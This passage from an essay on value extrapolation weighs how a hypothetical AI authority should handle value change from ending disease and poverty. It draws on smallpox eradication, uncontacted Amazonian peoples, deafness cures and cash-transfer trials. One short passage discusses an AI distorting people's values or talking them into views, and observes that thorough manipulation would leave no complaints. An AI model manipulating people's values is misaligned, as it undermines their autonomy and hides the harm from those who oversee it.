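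This can be calculated in a simplified version that leaves out the influence of friends and chance. Suppose a person's values start at 0 and the values that suit their new circumstances are at 1. At each step the person covers 10 per cent of the distance to 1, but the assistant also pulls them 30 per cent of the way back to a record frozen at 0. They settle at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If the assistant keeps updating its record, however slowly, both eventually reach 1. Relief on a global scale would be a large change of circumstances, so a verdict based on a frozen record could keep people attached to values that suited a poorer and sicker world. However, the simulation treats fitting one's circumstances as a benefit, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.

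### Growth that people would endorse

Some changes in values are improvements, and some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand. Suppose that in a fifth of all cases the cure leads people who would have valued B to value A instead, raising the chance of A from 30 to 50 per cent. If the AI serves the new values, it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 8.0 by those values, but 6.0 by the old ones. If it follows the record, it scores 6.8 by the old values and 6.0 by the new. Each policy scores higher than the other by its own standard, so choosing between them requires a view on whether the change was for the better.

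*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, gives working criteria for judging whether an AI has distorted a person's values or helped them develop legitimately. A change counts as legitimate development if the new position fits the person's deeper commitments. The signs of distortion are that the person adopts the AI's moral framing wholesale and later rejects it, or complains that the AI talked them into something. These are sensible signs to look for in a conversation, but they would miss the most successful manipulation, because a person whom an AI had changed completely would have no regrets to report.

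An AI authority could consider the opinions of both the earlier and the later self. It might describe the change to people beforehand, ask whether they would welcome it, and ask again afterwards. A woman who says before treatment that she hopes to become less fearful, and is glad afterwards that she did, has approved of the change twice. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose, as a general aim, that changes in preferences should be reflectively endorsed and protected against manipulation. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would instead weigh a person's past, present and expected future values together. This avoids giving one self total authority, but somebody still has to set the weights.

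### What counts as doing nothing

Several of these rules compare what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inactive policy exists, but acknowledge that it can be hard to define. A news recommender, for instance, has to show people something. They treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

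An AI authority has the same difficulty with far more at stake. Doing nothing could mean that it was never built, that it exists but sits idle, or that it keeps the peace but gives no other help. In the first case, people might have fought a war or built a different AI. In the second, starving people know that a machine could end their hunger and isn't doing so, which would surely affect their opinions of it and perhaps of much else. The third seems the most natural for an authority that already governs, but it assumes that keeping the peace is neutral.

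People change under all of these baselines. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys linking differences in values between generations to economic security, so a child who grows up hungry will probably have different values from one who does not. Feeding the child counts as influence if the baseline is neglect, and neglecting the child counts as influence if the baseline is a world in which the child has enough to eat.

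The AI could partly address this problem by calculating what people would come to value under several baselines and checking whether the differences affect its decision. A person the AI had never helped and a person living under an idle AI might disagree about how much power it should have, but both would probably want a child with cholera treated. The AI could then treat the child without deciding which baseline was correct. A proposal to make everyone less aggressive would be harder to decide, because people who had just lived through a war might welcome it, while people who had known only peace might see no need for it.

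## Curing disease, from vaccines to deafness

A child who recovers from cholera is much the same child as before, but other cures change more. Medical care for a people living in isolation ends their isolation. A treatment that lets a deaf baby hear affects which language the child grows up using and which people they feel at home with. An AI authority able to cure everything would face all of these cases at once, and it should not treat them all the same way.

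### Smallpox

The severe form of smallpox killed about 30 per cent of known cases, and doctors had no treatment. Our World in Data's *Smallpox* gives an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century. The disease was still killing 2 million people a year in 1966, when the World Health Organization launched its final campaign, according to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. If smallpox had kept killing 2 million people a year, nearly 100 million more people would have died since then. KFF Health News cites an estimate that eradication prevents at least 5 million deaths each year. The campaign cost about $300 million over ten years.

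At first the campaign aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each country's population. This failed in some places because the people vaccinators missed were clustered together. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review of the campaign written to help malaria programmes, gives the example of Central Java, where a 1969 survey found that more than 95 per cent of 23 million people had been vaccinated. The region still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the unvaccinated. The campaign switched to searching for cases and vaccinating everybody near them. Vaccinators then had far fewer people to persuade, but each refusal mattered more because one unprotected household next to a case could keep an outbreak going.

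Most communities cooperated, often because they trusted their leaders. But in the Indian state of Bihar, KFF Health News reports, some people did not want to interfere with the will of Shitala, the goddess of smallpox, and others objected to the use of cows to make the vaccine. Pilgrims at Pawapuri refused on religious grounds until officials persuaded them through their religious head, according to The India Forum's *Past and Present*. Some vaccinators used force. Stanley Music, an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh, recalled: "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them." In Bihar in 1975, health officials and police broke into a family's house at midnight, held people down and vaccinated them. Nepali Times says that such coercion was uncommon but that official reports often left it out, so its extent is hard to judge.

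Many of the people who refused vaccination still wanted protection from smallpox. *Smallpox in Two Systems of Knowledge* (Apffel Marglin, 1987) describes an older Indian practice called variolation, in which a practitioner pricked the skin with matter from a smallpox sore while reciting prayers to the goddess. It usually caused a mild illness and then immunity. Most Indians preferred it to vaccination, but the British colonial government banned it in 1865 and made vaccination compulsory in several provinces, so resistance became partly a protest against foreign rule. The government did have a medical reason to prefer vaccination, because variolated people, unlike vaccinated people, could infect others. People widely agreed that they wanted to be safe from smallpox, but agreed much less about who should protect them and how.

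An AI authority might have avoided most of the force by guarding houses, as Nepal did in the last months of its campaign. Guards there kept infected people in and unvaccinated visitors out. Smallpox takes up to two weeks to appear and about another three and a half weeks to run its course, so guarding a household through one case would take roughly 40 days. This is still coercion, though nobody is vaccinated by force. It also leaves any unvaccinated children in the house exposed to a disease that kills three in ten patients. Extrapolated humanity would probably want those children vaccinated over their parents' objections, and that seems right.

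Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the smallpox virus, even though the disease has been eradicated. Governments have discussed destroying these stocks for decades, but in 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping them for research, with another review due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. An inspection team visited the American laboratory in April and May 2026. The virus therefore remains available if people later find a reason to want it, but it could also escape. In 1978 an accident at a British laboratory infected two people and killed one. The variolators' craft, by contrast, is gone for good, and Apffel Marglin disputes the usual assumption that this was no real loss.

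Ending smallpox may also have changed what people value. In seventeenth-century Britain, families did not regard children as full members until they had survived the disease. It would be perverse to withhold a vaccine to preserve that attitude. Religious practice survived better than many modernisers expected. Ten years after India's last cases, tens of thousands of people were attending an annual festival for the smallpox goddess in an industrial suburb of Calcutta.

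### Peoples who live in isolation

More than 50 societies in the Amazon basin have little or no contact with outsiders. Nobody can vaccinate them without meeting them, and the visitors may expose the group to measles or influenza for the first time. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies. The median epidemic struck a group of 180 and killed 32 within a year, or 18 per cent. Mean mortality was 25 per cent, and the worst epidemic killed 97 per cent of the group.

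These are rates for single epidemics, and a newly contacted people could suffer several. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports cumulative population losses of 90 per cent among the Nambikwara in the eight years to 1956, and 75 per cent among the Karajá in the sixteen years to 1956. For decades, Brazil's official policy was to send missions to contact isolated peoples. Its indigenous affairs department, FUNAI, abandoned this policy in the late 1980s because of the deaths, and began protecting isolated peoples' land instead.

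Robert Walker and Kim Hill, two of the anthropologists behind the epidemic study, criticised the no-contact policy in a June 2015 editorial in *Science*. They argued that isolation can't last, because loggers, miners and drug smugglers are already pushing groups out of their territories, and that an accidental meeting is far more dangerous than a planned one. Under their plan for contact, as summarised in ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, doctors and cultural translators would stay for at least a year, with enough food and a system for monitoring people's health.

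Their case rests partly on falling death rates. The statistical model in the epidemic study predicts that an epidemic following a contact in 2015 would kill 10 per cent of the group, down from 24 per cent in 1963, but that would still be 18 deaths in a group of 180. The recent trend is also uncertain because the data include only four epidemics since 2000, two of them hepatitis. Hill's experience suggests that good care can reduce deaths much further. A missionary family has looked after one band of 35 Ache in Paraguay since 1979, and none of them died from contact. But the care has to continue. Missionaries cared for the Yora in Peru for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks.

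Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* replied that isolated peoples are thriving where their land is protected, and that any contact must be their own choice. It also describes contact by outsiders as always fatal, which the Ache case contradicts. A letter in *Science*, *Isolated tribes* (2015), objected that oil companies, loggers and governments would take over any programme of contact to get at the resources. The journalist Jo Griffin reported that FUNAI's experts called the idea a violation of these people's right to determine their own lives. Olímpio Guajajara, whose own people have long had contact with outsiders, said it would be "another genocide".

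Brazil has kept its policy, and Colombia has adopted protocols that guarantee isolated peoples' right to self-determination, according to Scientific American's *The Race to Save Colombia’s Uncontacted Tribes from Outsiders*. The policy doesn't prevent treatment for people who come forward. In 2014, government medics treated members of a group now known as the Txapanawa, who had caught influenza after walking out of the forest in western Brazil.

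An AI authority would remove some of these objections, since it would not go on leave and no oil company could overrule it. But it would strengthen the objection about self-determination, because a people who disliked the arrangement would have nobody to appeal to.

Nobody in this dispute has asked the isolated peoples what they want, since asking would itself be contact. Hill reports that people who have left isolation often say they had stayed there because they feared death or enslavement. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* describes one of the editorial's main assumptions as the belief that isolated peoples would leap at the chance of contact if they had full information. That is the kind of extrapolation CEV calls for, and it may be right. But the evidence comes only from people who survived contact, and what happened to them may have changed their minds.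 Some peoples have also made their refusal plain without being asked. The Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands, for example, killed a missionary who landed there in 2018.

Arbital expressly includes uncontacted tribes in CEV's extrapolation base, along with very young children, on the grounds that ignoring living people because they are powerless would be unfair and that they will have to live in the resulting future. Inclusion alone gives the tribes little protection, because they are a few thousand people among 8.2 billion. They would depend on the rule that a strong objection counts for more than a request. Yudkowsky also thought that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, though he expected different precautions to apply to an AI.

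Leaving people alone also has a downside. In a 2007 study of longevity among hunter-gatherers, Gurven and Kaplan found that on average only 57 per cent of children lived to fifteen, compared with 67 per cent among hunter-gatherers who had come into closer contact with the outside world. Ordinary contact was therefore associated with only a modest improvement, but an AI authority could presumably offer much better medicine, and most of those children die of things doctors can treat.

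An AI authority could take a middle course with isolated peoples. Diseases often reach them through a chain of neighbours, so the authority could vaccinate the neighbours, keep loggers and miners out, and station doctors nearby for anyone who comes to ask for help. Nobody in the group would have to meet a stranger. Children in the group would still die of pneumonia, and the authority would have to accept that until it had a much better idea of what their parents would want.

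### Implants for deaf children

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. When American regulators approved implants for children aged two and over in 1990, the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision. Many of its members considered themselves part of a community with its own language, and saw the surgery as an attempt by hearing people to remove children from it. In 2000 the association accepted implants as one option among several and urged that children also learn to sign.

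The dispute is hard because the decision can't wait until the child is old enough to make it. Sharma, Dorman and Spahr found in 2002 that children who received a cochlear implant before about three and a half usually developed normal timing in the brain's response to sound, while those implanted after seven usually did not. Waiting until the child can choose therefore loses much of the benefit. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents. Most of these parents have never met a deaf adult socially, and they have to decide within a few years.

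Supporters of early implants point out that most of the world speaks, and that a child who can hear has more jobs, friends and partners to choose from. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in a 2005 defence of Deaf culture, answered that much of this disadvantage comes from how the hearing majority arranges society. The history of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, supports him. Hereditary deafness was once so common there that about one person in 25 in one town was deaf. Nora Groce's 1985 history describes how hearing islanders signed too, and deaf people married, farmed and held office like anybody else. The island removed the social disadvantage of deafness, though deaf islanders still couldn't hear a shout or a piano.

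Both sides have reason to support early sign language and better access to speech. A deaf child who gets neither clear sound nor sign language in the early years may never become fluent in any language. This harms the child on every view of deafness, and sign language prevents it whether or not the child later has surgery. Without operating on anyone, an AI authority could provide fluent signing companions for every deaf infant, teach the parents to sign, and caption or interpret everything said in public.

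Gene therapy has made the question more pressing because a successful treatment can't be turned off, while a child with an implant can be deaf again by taking off its outer part. A few per cent of children born deaf have faults in a gene called OTOF, which the inner ear needs to pass sound signals to the nerve. Surgeons inject a harmless virus carrying a working copy. In a Shanghai trial reported in 2024, five of six treated children gained hearing. In Regeneron's trial of a similar therapy, reported in October 2025, nine of twelve children met the main target for hearing within 24 weeks, and three reached normal levels.

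If nearly every family accepted such a cure, the choice would also change for those who didn't. Suppose a city has 1,000 people who have been deaf from childhood, enough for a school, a theatre and a few clubs. If nine in ten families choose the cure, the next generation has only 100, and the school probably closes. A deaf child's life is then lonelier, which gives the remaining families a stronger reason to choose the cure. Their sign language may disappear within two generations, even though no one was forced to choose the cure. Recording the language would preserve its grammar, but it wouldn't replace the community that used it.

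### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul used cochlear implants as an example in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, she argued, teach people what something is like in a way that no description can, and some also change what they care about. An experience that does both undermines the usual method of choosing rationally, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. A woman deaf from birth can't assign a value to hearing because she doesn't know what it is like. If she finds out, the standards she would have judged it by may change.

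Her standards change, as Bob's did when he came to prefer conspiracy theories after an AI showed him some. She may be glad of her choice whether she has the operation or refuses it, so her later satisfaction is poor evidence that she chose well. Surveys in which adults with implants, or Deaf adults without them, report being content are poor evidence for the same reason.

Several philosophers have replied that the first difficulty is less serious than Paul thinks, because people can learn from others who have made the same choice and can assign probabilities to how much they would enjoy something without knowing what it is like. An AI authority with good models of millions of minds would be even better at this, but it could predict both of the woman's future opinions perfectly and still not know which to act on. Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become,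 which is a reasonable question for an adult but one that a baby cannot answer.

Elizabeth Barnes challenges the assumption that there is something to cure. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that physical disability is a way of being different that can be bad in some respects but is not in itself bad for people overall. A deaf man misses music, but he may also enjoy a closeness among signers that hearing people rarely experience. Whether he is better or worse off depends on the rest of his life and on how others treat him. Barnes compares disability to being gay, which can also make life harder in a hostile society without being a misfortune. She gives considerable weight to what disabled people report about their own lives. Albrecht and Devlieger found in 1999 that 54 per cent of people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Critics suspect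 that such people have lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances, but hearing people's horror of deafness may be shaped just as much by their own circumstances.

The standard objection to Barnes is that if deafness is only a difference, deafening a hearing baby should be no worse than giving a deaf baby hearing. Barnes answers that there are strong reasons not to interfere drastically with someone else's body, even when the result is no worse for them. This explains why it is wrong to deafen an adult, who would lose a career, friends and habits. It explains less well why almost everybody would also be appalled at deafening a newborn, who has none of these to lose. Her answer also counts against treating deaf babies whose families haven't asked for it, though she might welcome that implication.

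Neither argument gives an AI authority a reason to withhold a cure from people who ask for one. A deaf adult who wants gene therapy should have it, and a child probably should too if the parents chose it after hearing from both deaf and hearing adults. But the arguments do count against routinely treating every deaf newborn. Yudkowsky's collective procedure might well favour routine treatment, because nearly everyone it extrapolates can hear. He defended giving a large majority this kind of say over infants, and asked readers whether they were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority".

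The authority might do better to make the treatment work later in life. In a 2025 trial of OTOF therapy at five Chinese hospitals, all ten patients, aged between one and 24, gained some hearing. On average, the quietest sound they could detect fell from 106 decibels to 52, and children between five and eight responded best. But understanding speech takes more than hearing sounds, and it is harder to learn late. If an AI authority could restore a young adult's ability to learn it, a deaf child could grow up signing and decide at eighteen whether to have the treatment.

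### Whether less disease changes what people value

Even cures that don't change any patient's character might change a population. According to the parasite-stress hypothesis, associated with the biologist Randy Thornhill and the psychologist Corey Fincher, where infection is common, people become warier of strangers and follow their own group's customs more closely, because both habits once reduced the risk of catching a disease. If the hypothesis is right, a world without infectious disease would gradually become more individualistic and more open to outsiders, and a verdict based on its people would reflect this.

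Fincher, Thornhill and colleagues reported in 2008 that countries with more infectious disease in the past scored much lower on a standard measure of individualism. The correlation was strong, at about −0.7, so each statistically accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Tybur and colleagues surveyed 11,501 people in 30 countries in 2016 and found that more parasite stress was associated with more traditional values, but not with a greater wish for some groups to dominate others. This counts against the part of the hypothesis about hostility to strangers.

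The evidence that infection causes these differences is much weaker. Countries with a lot of infection also tend to be hot and poor, and neighbouring countries share religions and ancestors, so 70 countries are not 70 independent tests. When Bromham and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry and proximity in 2018, the links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy or sexual attitudes became weak or vanished. Links with collectivism, traditionalism and religiosity survived, but parasites predicted these no better than climate, population size or the variety of other living things did. Hackman and Hruschka found a similar problem within the United States in 2013. Differences in how early people have children explained family ties and violence better than infection did.

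Studies that track changes over time are closer to what an AI authority would need, but their results conflict. Varnum and Grossmann found in 2016 that infection fell in the United States and Britain before gender equality improved. But in their earlier study of American individualism, only changes in the kinds of work people did reliably preceded its rise. Disease fell as individualism rose, but they found no clear evidence that disease had held individualism back.

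An AI authority should therefore expect ending infectious disease to shift people's values somewhat, though it can't say how much of the shift would come from health itself and how much from the schooling and income that health makes possible. This is a reason to record people's values before a worldwide campaign if doing so takes hours, but a poor reason to delay the campaign by a year, because the feared change is a modest drift towards tolerance and independence and may not happen at all.

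### What the word "disease" decides

Fighting smallpox, malaria, measles and cholera passes a test of near-universal agreement, provided the test applies to the goal and not to each method. Some people will refuse a particular vaccine, and their refusal is a reason to look for another method before using force. Protecting isolated peoples by vaccinating their neighbours and guarding their borders also passes, but visiting them uninvited does not. Treating deafness passes when the patient asks for it, but a programme to treat all deaf newborns fails because many of the people who know deafness best reject the idea that it needs curing.

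An instruction to "cure disease" doesn't account for these differences. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defined disease, roughly, as a part of the body working less well than is normal for the species. Deafness is plainly a disease by this definition, but the definition is meant to be free of values, so a machine using it could find every disease and still have no grounds for treating any of them. Jerome Wakefield's rival account of disorder also requires the failure to be harmful, which supplies a reason to act. But Barnes and her critics disagree about whether deafness is harmful, and a machine using Wakefield's account would have to settle that dispute before it could list the disorders. Whether ageing is a disease raises the same difficulty.

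Asking the people affected what they want is slower than applying either definition, but it works better. Most people with severe hearing loss lost their hearing later in life, and with it easy conversation with friends who can't sign. Very few of them think this makes them part of a culture, and an AI authority could offer them treatment on its first day. A woman who has signed since infancy might have the same hearing test results and want no treatment, so an AI that relied only on those results would get either her case or theirs wrong.

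## Ending extreme poverty

An AI authority told to end extreme poverty would have less trouble interpreting the order than one told to cure disease. Few people who live on less than $3 a day want to go on living that way, whereas deaf people disagree about whether deafness needs curing. MacAskill assumed in passing that humanity might fix such problems before its long reflection. It is harder to say whether people would want a different future once they were no longer poor, and whether the extrapolation should then use what they wanted before or after.

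### What it would cost

The World Bank projects that in 2026, 811 million people, or 9.8 per cent of the world's population, live on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for local prices. Without stronger growth, it expects the number to be higher in 2030 than it is now. People below that threshold consume $1.95 a day on average, only 15 cents more than in 1990, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026).

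The average person below the line is therefore $1.05 a day short. For 811 million people over a year, that comes to about $311 billion at the adjusted prices, and a good deal less at market exchange rates, because a dollar goes further in poor countries. But governments can't pay each household exactly what it lacks, because they don't know what every household consumes. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) modelled payments based on things officials can check, such as what a house is built of. They estimated that reducing the global poverty rate to 1 per cent would cost $318 billion a year, which is 0.3 per cent of world output and about a seventh of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks.

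That estimate uses the older, lower poverty line of $2.15 a day. In the 23 countries that Sahoo and colleagues studied, where about half of the world's poorest people live, using the $3.00 line raised the cost by a factor of 1.6. If the same factor applied everywhere, the total would be about $510 billion, or roughly half of one per cent of world output. At the old line, the payments in the 23 countries came to $170 billion a year. An AI authority with perfect knowledge of each household could close the same gap for about $31 billion, but it would have to watch everybody's spending, and it could easily afford to overpay instead.

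### Growing up secure

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued for decades that people's values depend on whether they grew up taking survival for granted. His *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) combines two hypotheses. The first is that people give priority to whatever they lack, so hungry people put food and safety first, while well-fed people care more about freedom, belonging and self-expression. The second is that basic values form mostly before adulthood and change little afterwards.

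He tested this by asking people to choose the most important goals from a list. He called some goals materialist, such as fighting rising prices or maintaining order, and others post-materialist, such as free speech and more say in government. In six Western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. By 2006 the young people of 1970 had not become more materialist with age. Countries differed even more than age groups. Materialists led by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, but post-materialists led by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden.

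If Inglehart is right, ending poverty would change the values of a live base, but slowly. He expected a lag of 15 or 20 years before children raised in prosperity reached voting age. An AI that fed everyone during a one-year extrapolation would therefore change few adults' priorities. If the extrapolation took a century, nearly everyone in the base would have grown up secure. The change can also reverse. *Cultural Evolution* describes an "Authoritarian Reflex", in which people who feel their survival is at risk close ranks behind a strong leader and reject outsiders. An authority that ended poverty and then let it return might change people's values more than one that had never helped.

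Inglehart's survey index has weaknesses. He acknowledged that people choose "fighting rising prices" more often when prices are rising. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that the short version of his list of goals misled researchers during periods of unemployment because it included no goal about jobs.

A larger difficulty comes from the World Values Survey, the main international source for such comparisons. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Acceptance of divorce, homosexuality and other personal choices rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but stayed about the same across Asia and Africa, although many Asian countries grew much richer. The share of Australians who thought children should learn obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to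 49 per cent. Inglehart's partial answer was that materialism rises in the early stages of industrialisation. Jackson and Medvedev did find that countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, but a country's location predicted its values increasingly well.

Values may also affect wealth. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis of 49 nations by the political scientist Christian Welzel, in which rising wealth predicted later support for personal freedom, and that support predicted later wealth. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* goes further, presenting a rival theory that economies could not develop until people had become less attached to religious custom and to their own ethnic group. If it is right, giving people money might change their values much less than Inglehart's comparisons suggest.

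### What cash has done to people's values

Richer Americans vote more and are more conservative about economics, but as OpenResearch's *Key Findings* explains, it was unclear whether income was the cause. Randomised trials can test this because chance decides who receives the money. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports a trial in which a non-profit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The payments had no detectable effect on political participation, and the results were precise enough to rule out an effect on turnout as large as the correlation between income and voting would predict. Political preferences mostly stayed the same.

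Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues, in *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children*, studied much poorer people in rural Kenya, where a programme gave $1,076 to randomly chosen households. Three years after the payments, they used surveys and games with real rewards to measure how generous and cooperative 4,022 children were. They found no consistent difference between children whose families had received money, children of neighbouring families, and a control group. In another Kenyan programme, which supported households caring for orphans, payments had a negligible average effect on people's patience after four years.

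Two other cases show some change. In Uganda, the government gave grants of nearly $400 a person to 265 groups of young people, chosen at random from 535 eligible groups. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala found that after four years recipients earned 38 per cent more, but were no more likely to support the ruling party and campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition. In the United States, members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began receiving a share of casino profits in the 1990s. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* reports that children from the poorer families who received payments voted more as adults, although their parents' voting did not change. The payments were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's, but Inglehart's second hypothesis does predict a change in the children and none in the parents.

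All these effects are tiny compared with the gap between Pakistan and Sweden. Income may not cause that gap, or people may need an entire secure childhood before their values shift. A payment due to end after three years may also fail to make anyone feel secure. An AI authority's relief would be permanent and universal, which no trial has tested.

### What people ask for when they are poor

A record of people's values made before relief would have distortions of its own. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, without noticing the change. Elster called this an adaptive preference and distinguished it from deliberately learning to want less.

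In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. The economist Amartya Sen thought the widows were in fact worse off and had learned to expect little. Martha Nussbaum, who has written about adaptive preferences, met badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think of it as something they could change. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. An AI that recorded their wishes before the programme might have concluded that they didn't much mind lacking clean water.

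Nussbaum's answer was a list of things every person should be able to have or do, whether or not they ask for them. The philosopher Serene Khader agrees that some preferences are bad for the people who hold them, but warns against assuming that poor people can't judge their own interests. A woman who gives most of the food to her husband may know that she is hungry. If he controls the money, she may do this to keep his goodwill, and insisting that she eat first could leave her worse off. Khader thinks outsiders should work out with such women what they want and what stands in their way before trying to change either.

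Aid agencies have misjudged people in less dramatic ways. In *Customized Cash Transfers*, Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus studied payments from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households and that Niehaus helped to found. The charity let 513 low-income households in Kenya help choose how they would receive about $1,000. Government programmes usually pay small regular amounts, but 98 per cent of these households wanted one or two large payments. Many also wanted the money later, and Kansikas and colleagues found that receiving it later in the year raised income a year and a half afterwards. The households' choices were sensible, but they still depended on how short of money people were that week, as those with slightly more cash when they chose were more willing to wait.

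Poverty may also make people think less clearly, though this is less certain. In 2013 Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that 464 sugar-cane farmers in Tamil Nadu did better on reasoning tests after the harvest, when they had money, than before it. The researchers also asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine a car repair. Poorer shoppers did worse on the tests when the repair cost $1,500 than when it cost $150, while richer shoppers did equally well in both cases. Wicherts and Scholten objected that the mall result weakened when they used shoppers' actual incomes instead of dividing the shoppers into rich and poor.

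Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. In 2016, Carvalho, Meier and Wang tested low-income Americans just before or just after payday and found no difference in their reasoning, although people waiting for their pay were more impatient about money. In 2018, a large replication project failed to reproduce an earlier finding that players given few turns in a game became mentally tired. The original researchers then repeated their experiments with more people and also found no such tiredness, but they confirmed that players with few turns borrowed too many from later rounds. In 2021, O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies of scarcity, with some clear successes and some clear failures.

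The best evidence that money worries impair thinking comes from an experiment in which Kaur and colleagues paid some Indian factory workers earlier than others. The workers paid earlier produced 7 per cent more and made fewer careless mistakes, and the effect was concentrated among the poorest. Designers of an extrapolation procedure should therefore expect poverty to affect what people ask for and how patient they are, but they have no grounds for treating the poor as incapable of reasoning.

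### Whether relief spoils the answer or repairs it

After relief from poverty, a man who cared only about the price of rice may come to care about free speech as well. This could look like damage to his values if relief gave him a new one, or like repair if he had always valued free speech but poverty kept him from acting on it. Inglehart leaned towards the second explanation, because he thought nearly everyone wants freedom but attends to urgent needs first. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, similarly describes lower aspirations as partly a result of living in extreme poverty. If the second explanation is right, the man's later account of his values is more complete, and an extrapolation that worked properly would have predicted it while he was still hungry.

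Asking him which answer he prefers won't settle it, because he will judge by his current values. A better sign is whether his new views suit whoever helped him. People who depend on a giver have reasons to say what the giver wants to hear, and relief that removes this dependence should make them freer to disagree. The Ugandan recipients fit that description, as do households in north-eastern Brazil, where researchers gave water cisterns to randomly chosen families. These families asked politicians for fewer favours and voted less often for the sitting mayor, since their earlier votes had partly been a way to get help during drought.

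An AI authority could use the same sign to check its own relief. Suppose 70 per cent of people in a hungry region approve of its rule, and 95 per cent approve after it feeds them. Some of the increase is reasonable, because they have learned that the authority keeps its promises. But some may come from fear of losing the food. The authority could guarantee supplies for ten years, whatever anyone says, and then ask again. If approval fell to 75 per cent, most of the increase had come from people trying to keep their food, and the procedure should not count that part as a considered view.

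Food would also reach some regions a few weeks before others, however hard the authority worked. If the order were random, the AI could compare people's values in places that had received help with those in places still waiting, without delaying any food for the experiment. This would not solve the problem of what counts as doing nothing, since the people still waiting would know that help was coming. But it would show whether relief was changing values quickly enough to matter before the extrapolation finished.

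### Letting people starve for now

Moller (2006) argues in *Should we let people starve* that a donor with a fixed sum might save more people by giving it later. This argument for delaying relief has nothing to do with values. It assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, that there will still be people to save, and that either the cost of saving a life will fall or the donor's money will grow. Moller thinks both the falling cost and the growing money are likely, and adds that waiting often suits the donor too.

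Suppose a donor invests $100 at 5 per cent a year after inflation, while the cost of saving a life falls by 2 per cent a year. After ten years the donor has $163 and each life costs 18 per cent less to save, so the money saves twice as many people as it would have at the start. A donor could even buy a mansion that rises in value, live in it for 30 years and leave the proceeds to charity. Moller acknowledges that this sounds callous, and aims to explain the argument without vindicating it. He compares the donor to somebody who leaves one man to drown to save two people down the road.

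One objection is that the argument seems to recommend waiting forever. Moller replies that easily preventable deaths may end within a few centuries, and that a donor can't trust a bank or an executor for a thousand years. Another objection is that people saved now go on to work and raise families, which makes later generations better off. Moller accepts that delay loses some of these benefits but thinks they might not be large enough to outweigh the gains from waiting. Later evidence strengthens this second objection. Sahoo and colleagues cite an estimate that village economies in rural Kenya grew by $2.50 for every dollar of cash that came in, and some poor households can earn higher returns than an investment fund.

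None of this justifies an AI authority in delaying relief to finish an extrapolation. Moller's donor waits because the money can't save everyone and will save more people later. The authority can help all 811 million people this year and again next year, so withholding food today doesn't save anyone else. Moller's assumption that there will still be people to save also fails, because the authority expects to end poverty once it has its verdict. Any child who starves in the meantime adds to the total number of deaths.

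The cash trials provide no evidence that feeding people makes their considered wishes less reliable. An argument for waiting based on value shift would need such evidence, because it assumes that relieving hunger would make the extrapolation less accurate. Planning food deliveries would also take hardly any of the computing power of a machine able to model eight billion minds, so it would not create a real trade-off with the extrapolation.

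The authority might also hesitate because nobody can foresee what ending poverty will do over thousands of years. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale. The general could stop them immediately, but has no idea whether this would make the distant future better or worse. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. In a companion essay, Vinding argues that people who judge acts only by their consequences can agree. Suppose somebody is 95 per cent inclined to count every consequence for all time, and 5 per cent inclined to count only those that people can realistically assess. If the first approach gives no guidance, that person would act on the second.

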